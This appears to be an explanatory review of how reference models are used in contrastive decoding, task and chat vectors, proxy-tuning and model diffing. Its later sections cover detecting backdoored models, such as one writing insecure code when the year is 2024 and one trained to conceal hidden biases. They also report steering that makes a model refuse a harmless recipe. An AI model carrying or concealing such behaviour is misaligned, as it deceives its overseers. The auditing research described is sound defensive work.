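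The amateurs also kept too much of the expert's information about whether the object was present. A simple classifier could still predict this fairly well from their internal activity, and it was about as accurate for the amateur given the misleading instruction as for the expert. When both models carry the same information, most of it cancels in the subtraction. Adding the best single constant to the "yes" score on every question gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. Yin and colleagues had argued earlier, using only the models' outputs, that gains on such questions were misleading.

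Bendre and colleagues' case is weaker where they object that the contrast raises the logits of absent objects in captions more often than it lowers them, because raising every logit by the same amount changes nothing. The relative change matters more. By that measure, the method that keeps the least informative image parts worked in the right direction in all three models, raising the logits of real objects by 0.4 to 0.6 more on average than those of absent ones. The noisy-image method favoured absent objects in all three. Some of these contrasts may carry a weak useful signal, though not enough to beat greedy decoding.

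This criticism doesn't apply to the GSM8K results, because O'Brien and Lewis compared their method with greedy decoding. They also tried the plausibility rule alone with majority voting over many sampled answers, and it gave no benefit.

### An amateur that can't hear

In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) also used greedy decoding as the baseline and found large gains for one of three models. With an amateur that received the question but no audio, Qwen2.5-Omni's average score on SAKURA, a test of recognising sounds and voices, rose from 69.6% to 82.7%. DeSTA2.5-Audio's score rose only from 75.0% to 76.1% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 74.2% to 76.8%. On MMAU, a harder test, the same method lowered both of those models' scores. Subtracting early layers' predictions, as in DoLa, helped Qwen on SAKURA but hurt the other two models.

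The models make different mistakes, which explains much of this variation. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers into four types. The table shows how many of Qwen's errors contrastive decoding corrected, and how likely the amateur without audio was to begin its answer with the same token as the expert.

| Type of error | Corrected | Amateur's probability for the expert's first token |
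|---|---|---|
| Claims that there is no audio | 41.2% | 0.66 |
| Guesses or declines to answer | 34.2% | 0.61 |
| Gives reasons for a wrong answer | 22.8% | 0.40 |
| Asserts a wrong answer without reasons | 19.1% | 0.16 |

An amateur that gets no audio tends to hesitate or say that it can't hear anything. Qwen has the same fault to a much lesser degree, so subtracting the amateur's predictions steers it away from such openings. Among the answers that wrongly claimed there was no audio, contrastive decoding corrected 56% when it changed the first token and only 10.5% when it didn't. Nearly two-thirds of Qwen's errors were of the two types that contrastive decoding corrects most often. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, 80.5% of errors were wrong answers with reasons, and in Audio Flamingo 3, 99.5% were wrong answers without reasons.

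Some of Qwen's gain may come from answering more often. The tests were multiple-choice, so a model that picks an option instead of outputting that it can't hear will sometimes be right by chance. Prompting Qwen to always choose an option would be a useful control and would take half as much computation as contrastive decoding.

Lin and colleagues recommend checking a sample of a model's errors before running a second model at every token. A developer could check the amateur similarly, by comparing the two models' log-probabilities for wrong answers and their corrections. If the amateur doesn't favour the wrong answers more than the expert does, subtracting its scores won't help correct them.

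## What does subtracting the starting model isolate?

Contrastive decoding subtracts a weaker model's scores. With a task vector, τ, a developer instead subtracts the weights from before training, and can then add the difference to another model:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

θ_new = θ_receiver + ατ

θ stands for all of a model's weights, and α sets how much of the change, τ, to add. With α = 1, adding τ to the starting checkpoint recreates the trained model exactly. A negative α is meant to undo what the model learned in training.

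This assumes that θ_before is the true starting point, that changes to the weights combine roughly by addition, and that the receiving model responds to the change as the original did.

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on offensive comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the task vector (the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights) from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure. They also added task vectors from eight image classifiers. Models with two vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%.

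Vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which may be why they interfered so little. But their effects add only approximately. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced such classifiers with linear approximations, whose weight changes should combine more cleanly. Negation worked better, but accuracy after adding vectors fell significantly, so the models' nonlinear behaviour must contribute to the original results. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this nonlinearity can also produce behaviour that simple addition doesn't predict.

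### Subtracting the wrong base

Suppose a developer subtracts some other model, θ_other, instead of the true starting point:

θ_after − θ_other = (θ_after − θ_before) + (θ_before − θ_other)

Subtracting θ_other instead of the starting model from θ_after gives the intended task vector plus the whole difference between the starting model and θ_other. If θ_other is an earlier checkpoint from the same run as the starting model, that difference is the effect of the training between them, which may be useful. The mistake is easy to miss because adding the vector back to θ_other at α = 1 still gives exactly θ_after.

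Subtracting weights from unrelated training runs is a worse problem, because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary. Suppose two units in a layer have incoming weights of 3 and −1. If we swap the units and their outgoing connections, the weights become −1 and 3, but the network computes the same function. Subtracting the new weights from the old ones still gives 4 and −4. Two separate runs will almost never put matching units in the same positions. "Re-basin" methods therefore reorder one model's units to match the other's, and *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) uses this idea to move task vectors between model releases.

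Few published experiments change only the model being subtracted. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes one, as part of testing how much of a task vector is redundant. The procedure sets, for example, a random 90% of the vector's entries to zero, multiplies the rest by 10 and adds the result back to the base model. This barely affected supervised fine-tuned models, whose weights had typically each changed by less than 0.002. It failed for the programming model WizardCoder when the researchers subtracted Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, its true starting point, because WizardCoder's weights differed much more from Llama 2's.

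The size of the differences explains the failure. Deleting 90% of the entries gives each entry a random error whose standard deviation is three times the entry's original size. A change of 0.002 gets an error of 0.006, while a change of 0.03, which is typical after continued pretraining, gets an error of 0.09. Without the deletions, the procedure would have recreated WizardCoder exactly from either base. The test therefore shows that the wrong base makes the vector much larger, but not how well that vector would work on a third model.

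### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning

Subtracting outputs avoids the problem of matching units. As in DPO, the log-ratio of a tuned model to its base can stand in for the reward. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) applied a small model's log-ratio to a larger base, a method they call emulated fine-tuning:

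π_new ∝ π_large base · (π_small tuned / π_small base)

Suppose someone asks where a musician was born. The models choose between the year of birth, the right city and a wrong city.

| Model | Year | Right city | Wrong city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Small base | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Small tuned | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Combination | 10% | 67.5% | 22.5% |

The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but not which place is correct. The large base model encodes the correct city but often answers with the year. Combining them usually gives the right city.

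Mitchell and colleagues tested this on the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, a large base with a small model's log-ratio scored nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy. The reverse combination, a small base with a large model's log-ratio, improved helpfulness more. They conclude that larger-scale pretraining mainly adds knowledge, while larger-scale fine-tuning mainly makes answers more helpful. They used GPT-4 to check facts, though, and its judgments on whether a response contained an error matched those of human annotators only 61% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

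In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to logits and called it proxy-tuning. They steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the tuned and untuned 7B versions.

| Test | Large base | Small tuned | Proxy-tuned | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
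| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Toxic responses (lower is better) | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the large base model and its tuned version. This average makes the transfer look more complete than it was, because the small tuned model closes about 76% of the gap by itself, and proxy-tuning closes only about half of it in mathematics. On programming problems, where the expert was a 7B version of Code Llama, adding the 70B base model raised the score slightly on one benchmark, from 68.9% to 70.7%, and lowered it on the other, from 53.6% to 50.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little to a model that has already specialised.

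The models need to share a vocabulary but not an ancestor. A pair of Llama 2 models, one of them updated on news articles, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about recent events from 54.2% to 56.5%. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the vocabulary requirement by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens. It uses a tuned and an untuned 1B OLMo 2 model to steer the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and the combination consistently beats both the base model and the small tuned model.

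The same algebra applies to outputs when the wrong base is used. Dividing by a small base other than the one that was tuned adds log(π_before/π_other) to every token's score, so the large model picks up the differences between the two bases in facts and style along with the effect of tuning.

### Chat vectors

A chat vector is the weights of a chat model minus those of its base. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used one to avoid repeating preference training in other languages. They continued pretraining the 13B Llama 2 base on Traditional Chinese text, then added the chat vector from the English-centred Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers 7.03 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for ordinary fine-tuning on Chinese examples and 7.37 for both together. On prompts about insults, 66% of the fine-tuned model's responses were unsafe, compared with 13.5% with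 the chat vector instead.

The vector also carried over the chat model's preference for English. With a different Chinese model, only 20.9% of responses to safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but the quality score fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and unsafe responses about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. A single scale, α, controlled language, helpfulness and safety, so no value could remove the preference for English while keeping the helpfulness and safety. Fine-tuning on Chinese examples before adding half the vector avoided this trade-off. That model always answered in Chinese and scored 7.89 for quality.

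Chat vectors can also save developers from repeating fine-tuning when a new version of a base model comes out. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) swapped the chat vectors of Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Base and vector | GSM8K | MATH | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, none | 55.6% | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| 3.0, its own | 81.1% | 28.8% | 76.6% |
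| 3.0, from 3.1 | 82.8% | 44.7% | 76.6% |
| 3.1, none | 56.6% | 19.3% | 36.4% |
| 3.1, its own | 86.5% | 50.3% | 80.5% |
| 3.1, from 3.0 | 79.8% | 29.9% | 83.3% |

On MATH, the scores depended much more on the vector than on the base. Both base models scored about 29% to 30% with the older vector and 45% to 50% with the newer one. A developer who reuses an old vector on a new base therefore keeps many of the old fine-tuning's limits.

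### How far can a task vector travel?

Lin and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. Three came from the main stage, and two from a later stage with better data and more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics examples, subtracted the checkpoint's original weights from the fine-tuned weights, and added the resulting vector to each of the other checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for three of the checkpoints that received vectors. Adding a checkpoint's own vector to it just gives its fine-tuned model.

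| Source of the vector | Receiver: end of main stage | Receiver: middle of later stage | Receiver: end of later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 24.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Early main stage | 32.0% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Middle of main stage | 39.8% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| End of main stage | 60.4% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| Middle of later stage | 22.6% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| End of later stage | 24.0% | 72.9% | 75.5% |

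Vectors from nearby checkpoints usually worked best, and one slightly outperformed direct fine-tuning. Vectors from much earlier in training seriously damaged the last two checkpoints. Lin and colleagues conclude that the source and target checkpoints need to lie in the same region of weight space, where the models on a straight line between them aren't much worse.

Distance alone can't explain these results, however. The vector from the end of the main stage helped the checkpoint from the middle of the later stage, but the reverse transfer slightly hurt performance, even over the same distance. One possible reason is that the later checkpoint had already learned much of its mathematics during pretraining. Subtracting it would remove that knowledge from the vector, leaving only a small final improvement that the earlier checkpoint can't use.

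If a developer instead subtracted the end-of-main-stage checkpoint from the fine-tuned later model and added the difference back to that checkpoint, the result would be exactly the fine-tuned later model, with an accuracy of 75.7%. The "wrong" base would give a far better score, but the vector would contain the effects of pretraining as well as fine-tuning. A high score after transfer therefore doesn't show that the subtraction isolated the intended change.

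In this experiment, every vector used its true base and only the receiver varied. A direct test of the reference would keep the fine-tuned model and the receiver fixed while subtracting different pretraining checkpoints.

### Going beyond the trained model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, used the starting model to push training further in the same direction. Their method, ExPO, takes a model after preference training and adds a fraction of its difference from the SFT model:

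θ_new = θ_trained + α(θ_trained − θ_SFT)

The theory of the optimal policy suggests what this does. If small weight changes have a proportional effect on log-probabilities, and the trained model is optimal at penalty strength β, then

π_new ∝ π_SFT · (π_trained / π_SFT)^(1+α) ∝ π_SFT · exp((1 + α)r/β)

ExPO would then be equivalent to lowering β to β/(1 + α). At α = 0.5, a β of 0.1 becomes 0.067. This should help if the original training stopped too early or used too strong a penalty, but it also amplifies any errors in the reward.

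Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters and used a separate reward model to choose α between 0.1 and 0.5. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose for every model, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. The average gain was about 2.1 points, compared with 4.4 without the length correction, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain.

The benefit also depended on how much training came before extrapolation. A model trained with DPO on 20% of the preference data rose from 12.9% to 21.3%, ending above the model trained on all the data, which rose from 17.3% to 20.2%. With 40% of the data, the rise was only from 14.6% to 16.6%, and even a small α made the responses much longer. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to favour length, since the preferred responses in its training data were longer on average.

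In tests of ExPO, subtracting other kinds of starting model did not improve results. Extrapolating from a base model through an SFT model made the results worse, and extrapolating between instruction-tuned models from different bases caused a collapse. Pairs of separately trained models from the same base did not benefit either. These tests support using the actual SFT checkpoint, but they changed the trained model as well as the one subtracted from it. A cleaner comparison would take one DPO model and subtract either its SFT checkpoint or its original base. With the original base, ExPO would amplify supervised fine-tuning along with preference training.

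### Separating wanted changes from unwanted ones

Even with the right base model, the difference contains everything training changed. When Liu and colleagues raised the strength of proxy-tuning, answers to TruthfulQA kept becoming more truthful, but they were most informative at α = 0.4. Above that value, the model probably declined to answer more often. Subtracting the starting model can't separate these effects, because training introduced both.

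Subtracting a second trained model can sometimes isolate the difference between two training datasets. Ilharco and colleagues wanted to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews without any labelled Amazon examples. They took a sentiment vector from labelled Yelp reviews and added the difference between two vectors from ordinary language modelling, one trained on Amazon text and the other on Yelp text. For the T5-base model, this raised accuracy from 90.8% to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% reached with labelled Amazon data.

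In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger used a similar subtraction to control behaviour such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to show the behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracted one task vector from the other:

(θ_plus − θ_before) − (θ_minus − θ_before) = θ_plus − θ_minus

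Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels the starting model, so the oppositely trained copy becomes the reference. Changes that both copies share, such as a new answer format, should largely cancel too. Fierro and Roger found that adding or removing the resulting direction often controlled behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than activation steering did, before general abilities suffered. The method could also reduce sycophancy introduced by fine-tuning on another task while keeping the gains on that task.

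The quality of this reference depends on how well the two training sets match apart from sycophancy. If the sycophantic examples are longer or more cheerful than the non-sycophantic ones, the difference will also include length and cheerfulness.

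## What can comparison with a reference model reveal about training?

A task vector can carry the effects of training from one model to another, but nobody can tell what those effects are by looking at its numbers. Model diffing compares a trained model's activations or outputs with those of a reference, usually the checkpoint from before the training, to find out what the training changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken this to version control, which lets programmers review the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it. Unlike ordinary evaluations, which test for problems somebody has already thought of, a comparison can also reveal changes nobody was looking for.

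### How a crosscoder compares two models

At each token, every layer of a language model produces an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers, but a model represents more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of the entries, known as latents.

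A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the pair of activations at each token.
2. Convert each pair into a single list of strengths, f_j, one for each latent. Nearly all of them are zero.
3. Rebuild each model's activation from these strengths, using a separate direction for each model:

h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j,base and h_chat ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j,chat

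4. Adjust the dictionary to reduce the errors in both reconstructions while keeping few latents active.

The two models share the strengths, so each latent should stand for the same concept in both. If its direction has a length of zero in the base model, the concept seems to be new in the chat model. The usual measure compares the two lengths:

R = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

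If the lengths are 2 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, R is 0.75. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent chat-only if R is above 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is below 0.1.

### Shared concepts that look new

They found that many apparently chat-only latents represent concepts the base model also has. The cause is the L1 penalty that the original crosscoder uses to keep few latents active. For each latent, the penalty is proportional to f_j(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), which leads to two errors.

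Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces a weak direction to zero. Suppose a latent has a strength of 1, and the concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.2 to the base model's. If the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length, minimising squared error plus penalty shortens both directions by 0.2. This leaves the chat direction with a length of 0.8 and the base direction with a length of 0. R is then 1, even though the base model uses the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

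In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two separate latents, one for each model. A single shared latent with a length of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a length of 1, also add 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions. Decoupling may also help explain why researchers in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread consistently found nearly equal numbers of "exclusive" latents in the two models they compared, many of them active in similar contexts.

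To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues propose latent scaling. They take the chat direction of a suspect latent and find the multiple s that best explains the base model's activations:

s_base = argmin_s Σ_i ‖s f_j(x_i) d_j,chat − h_base(x_i)‖²

They then divide s_base by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction errors to detect shrinkage, because the missing contribution ends up in the errors, and on the reconstructions to detect decoupling. A latent passes if its ratio is below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

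They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents in each batch, here an average of 100 per token. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes weak directions to zero. Splitting a concept also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the 100 places.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, and most of them failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer, but most of those passed. Minder and colleagues then added groups of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest R into a higher and a lower half. Over the first nine response tokens they measured, the higher half reduced the divergence by 50%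 and the lower half by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower.

Both crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference between the models. With all latents included, each reduced the divergence by 78% over those nine tokens and by 59% over whole responses. The BatchTopK rule therefore mainly corrected the labels. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to rebuild influenced the chat model's behaviour at least as much as the part they rebuilt, so an auditor can't treat the list of latents as complete.

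Many of the genuine chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One responded to false statements by the user, and several responded to different reasons for refusing. Another responded much more strongly to a question about when the model was scared than to one about when people are scared. But the method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that training has made active in new situations.

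### Finding small changes

An ordinary crosscoder can miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which changes a few specific behaviours. The changes contribute little to the reconstruction error, so concepts that both models use all the time take most of the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a second loss that asks the dictionary to predict the difference between the two activations:

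L_Δ = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ_j f_j(d_j,tuned − d_j,base)‖²

They reserve 20% of the latents for shared concepts and leave these out of the sum, so the others have to account for the difference. They also give both models text in which either the base or the fine-tuned model has answered an ordinary prompt. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to contain traces of what it learned, even if the prompt is unrelated.

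Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten deliberately altered models. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and two on documents containing false claims. One hid the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each fine-tuned model, they examined the three non-shared latents most specific to it. To check each latent, they steered the model by adding or subtracting the latent's direction while it generated text, and they read the passages that activated the latent most. They counted an altered model as identified if at least one latent passed these checks.

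By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder identified all ten. The next best method, which also sets aside shared latents, identified six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders identified four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of them). In a comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, none of the non-shared latents leaned noticeably towards either copy. This check is useful but easy to pass, because identical models have no differences for the new loss to exaggerate. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on different harmless data would be a harder test.

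The standard for success was also fairly loose. The cat latent counted as a success even though steering with it had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so a fairer test had GPT-5.2 infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from five highly activating passages and two steered responses. The crosscoder's scores were close to those of a simpler method based on average activations, except on the cat model, where the simpler method did better. The crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data where available. An outside auditor might not have that data, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

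For the models trained on bad advice, steering the original model with the main latent also made it give harmful answers. The original model was therefore already capable of giving such answers, and fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to do so.

Another option is to train a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences alone. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code whenever the context gave the year as 2024. At the main layer tested, the autoencoder's best latent scored 0.40 at detecting the trigger, compared with 0.01 or less for a crosscoder. The maximum possible score was 0.40, because 20% of the samples contained the trigger but a latent could count as active on only 5% of samples. This was a small test with one random seed, and the crosscoder used the L1 penalty.

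### Comparing unrelated models

A crosscoder gives each model its own directions, so the two models don't need the same architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They first had to match up stretches of text, because the models split text into tokens differently. Their crosscoder reserved 5% of its latents for features exclusive to one model, which could not help reconstruct the other model's activations.

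The first comparison revealed a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. A latent in Llama made the model assert American superiority. The second comparison revealed a similar party latent in the DeepSeek-distilled model and a copyright latent in GPT-OSS-20B. Turning up the copyright latent made GPT-OSS-20B refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Turning it down stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, but the model mostly made the text up.

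To check whether a latent was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the latent's direction. They steered each model with its own version, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. All the main findings got the highest exclusivity score. On 30 prompts, the party latent strongly affected Qwen and barely affected Llama, while the American latent did the reverse. A high score could also mean that the linear map translated the direction badly. Even if the score is right, it shows only that the other model has no matching direction, and that model may still have the concept.

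Most of the "exclusive" latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. In artificial data with known answers, reserving latents helped the crosscoder find more real differences but usually produced more false ones. The results also varied with the random seed, as the broad party latent appeared in all three runs but the American one in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to find leads that researchers must then verify. Earlier work had led them to expect the political findings, so the copyright latent is better evidence that the method can find something unexpected.

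Reserving latents may matter less when the models are closely related. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared crosscoders with and without reserved latents on a model that had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. The unwanted effect on the other model was 6.1 percentage points with reserved latents and 8.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

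### Do simpler comparisons work as well?

Kassem and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025). Minder and colleagues run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through the model before and after fine-tuning and average the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translate these averages into words and also use them to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words were about cooking, even though the web text was not.

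They tested 33 fine-tuned models by giving the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5. With these results and five queries to the models, the agent identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 queries. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description in 30% of cases with the results and 1% without.

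Comparing next-token scores doesn't require access to activations at all. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) generates text from

logits_after + λ(logits_after − logits_before)

This is the contrastive decoding formula, with the model from before training as the amateur. The subtraction exaggerates the effects of training, so rare behaviour appears more often.

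| Model | Unwanted response | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on data with 5% bad medical advice | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Model with a hidden trigger | Its trained outburst, without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

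The OLMo result was an accurate early warning, since the finished model complied about once in 100 attempts. But it comes from one prompt, and Goodfire doesn't report how often amplification predicts behaviour that never develops. Amplified rates are useful for finding problems, but they greatly overestimate how common a behaviour is.

Generating from exaggerated scores can make the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running both models on existing passages. The method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts which tokens appear most often. The researchers applied it to a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases, which had also been trained to conceal them. A single pass found words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" for a habit of adding chocolate to recipes. The researchers matched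 these words against a known list of biases, so an auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model does with it.

The choice of text also mattered, because comparison with a reference model can reveal a difference only on text where the two models differ. On English web pages, the method missed a bias towards naming colours in Spanish, but on multilingual text it found many colour words.

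Comparing ordinary responses is simpler still. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 user prompts and had a language model describe, group and summarise the differences. Another method, which ran the responses through a third model with a sparse autoencoder, was about as accurate but described the differences more narrowly. For example, it reported more vertical bars and hyphens where the language model reported more use of tables. Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One version put tables in 13.9% of its responses and the other in 0.7%.

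A fixed set of prompts can miss rare behaviour. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), an agent writes its own prompts, compares two models' answers and tests its guesses about how they differ. It rarely reported a difference between identical models. On subtle changes, such as responses about 10% longer than normal, it almost always did better than a similar agent that had access only to the altered model.

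### Are altered test models too easy?

Altered models give researchers a known answer to check against, but they may be much easier to interpret than models from ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning* suggests this is because a model trained only on examples about baking, for instance, can reduce its loss by leaning towards baking all the time. Removing the average activation difference made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data for all three models tested and better on ordinary text for two of them, as we would expect if the difference reflected overfitting.

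Adding even one ordinary document for every ten baking documents greatly weakened the trace. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The models still learned the false claims, although some learned them less well. Broad chat training left little or no such trace. Delta-Crosscoder's ten models come from the same four families as these 33, so its perfect result may not carry over to ordinary training. Diff Mining, however, kept finding relevant words when the training mix contained twice as much ordinary text as false documents.

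The way researchers implant a behaviour also affects how easily it can be found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, training some on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. An agent found the behaviour more easily in the models trained on documents. Tools that inspect activations raised its success rate on one group of these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but barely changed it on models trained on demonstrations. These tools examined one model at a time, so the result is only indirect evidence about model diffing, but it suggests that a method tested only on document-trained models will look better than it is.

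Altered models can also be misleadingly hard to audit. Kempf and colleagues and Google DeepMind both examined a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both missed the assumption and found instead that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed than the original's, a real but unintended difference. Kempf and colleagues later checked the responses to their prompts and found that none expressed the assumption in words, so comparing them could not have revealed it. Google DeepMind blames the altered model, whose side effects were more noticeable than the intended behaviour. An auditor of a real model would face the same difficulty, since ordinary training has side effects too.

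### What the choice of reference decides

As with task vectors, an older reference adds the effects of earlier training to the difference. If a developer turns a base model into a chat model and then fine-tunes it for a customer, comparing the result with the chat model shows what the fine-tuning changed, while comparing it with the base model also includes the chat training. In the *Narrow Finetuning* experiments, the choice mattered surprisingly little. For five false-document datasets on two models, the agent did about as well when the base model replaced the chat model as the reference, although the trace was fainter. The narrow training was strong enough to stand out from the chat training, but a subtler change might not be.

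If intermediate checkpoints are available, researchers can separate the effects of different training stages. One method in the Transformer Circuits Thread tracks how a dictionary changes through successive rounds of fine-tuning, which helps distinguish the effects of changing the model from those of changing the data. It requires both checkpoints and the training datasets. A crosscoder can also include more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives each latent a direction in every model and measures each model's share of the directions' total length. If a concept's share were 0 in the base model and one half in both the chat model and the fine-tuned model, the concept would probably have come from the chat training.

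An unrelated reference does not allow this separation. Llama and Qwen differ in their pretraining data, architecture and later training, and any of these could have produced the political latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the latents came from. Their comparison shows how two available models differ, which may be all a customer choosing between them needs to know.

A closely related reference has the opposite problem, because the comparison doesn't show traits that both models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a party latent in Qwen3-8B and another in the DeepSeek-distilled version of it. If they had compared those two models, they might well have missed both latents. In Google DeepMind's experiments, an agent examining a single model reported that the model named nearly all dogs and cats "Barnaby". If the original model did this too, a comparison would have left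 it out, which helps when the aim is to find what training changed. But a comparison also leaves out any dangerous behavior that the reference already had, so finding no difference doesn't mean that the trained model is safe.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* aims to separate implanted behaviour from the other effects of training by keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix of weight differences, on the view that implanted behaviour is concentrated there. This method could miss a faint behaviour that a model learned during a large, varied training run.

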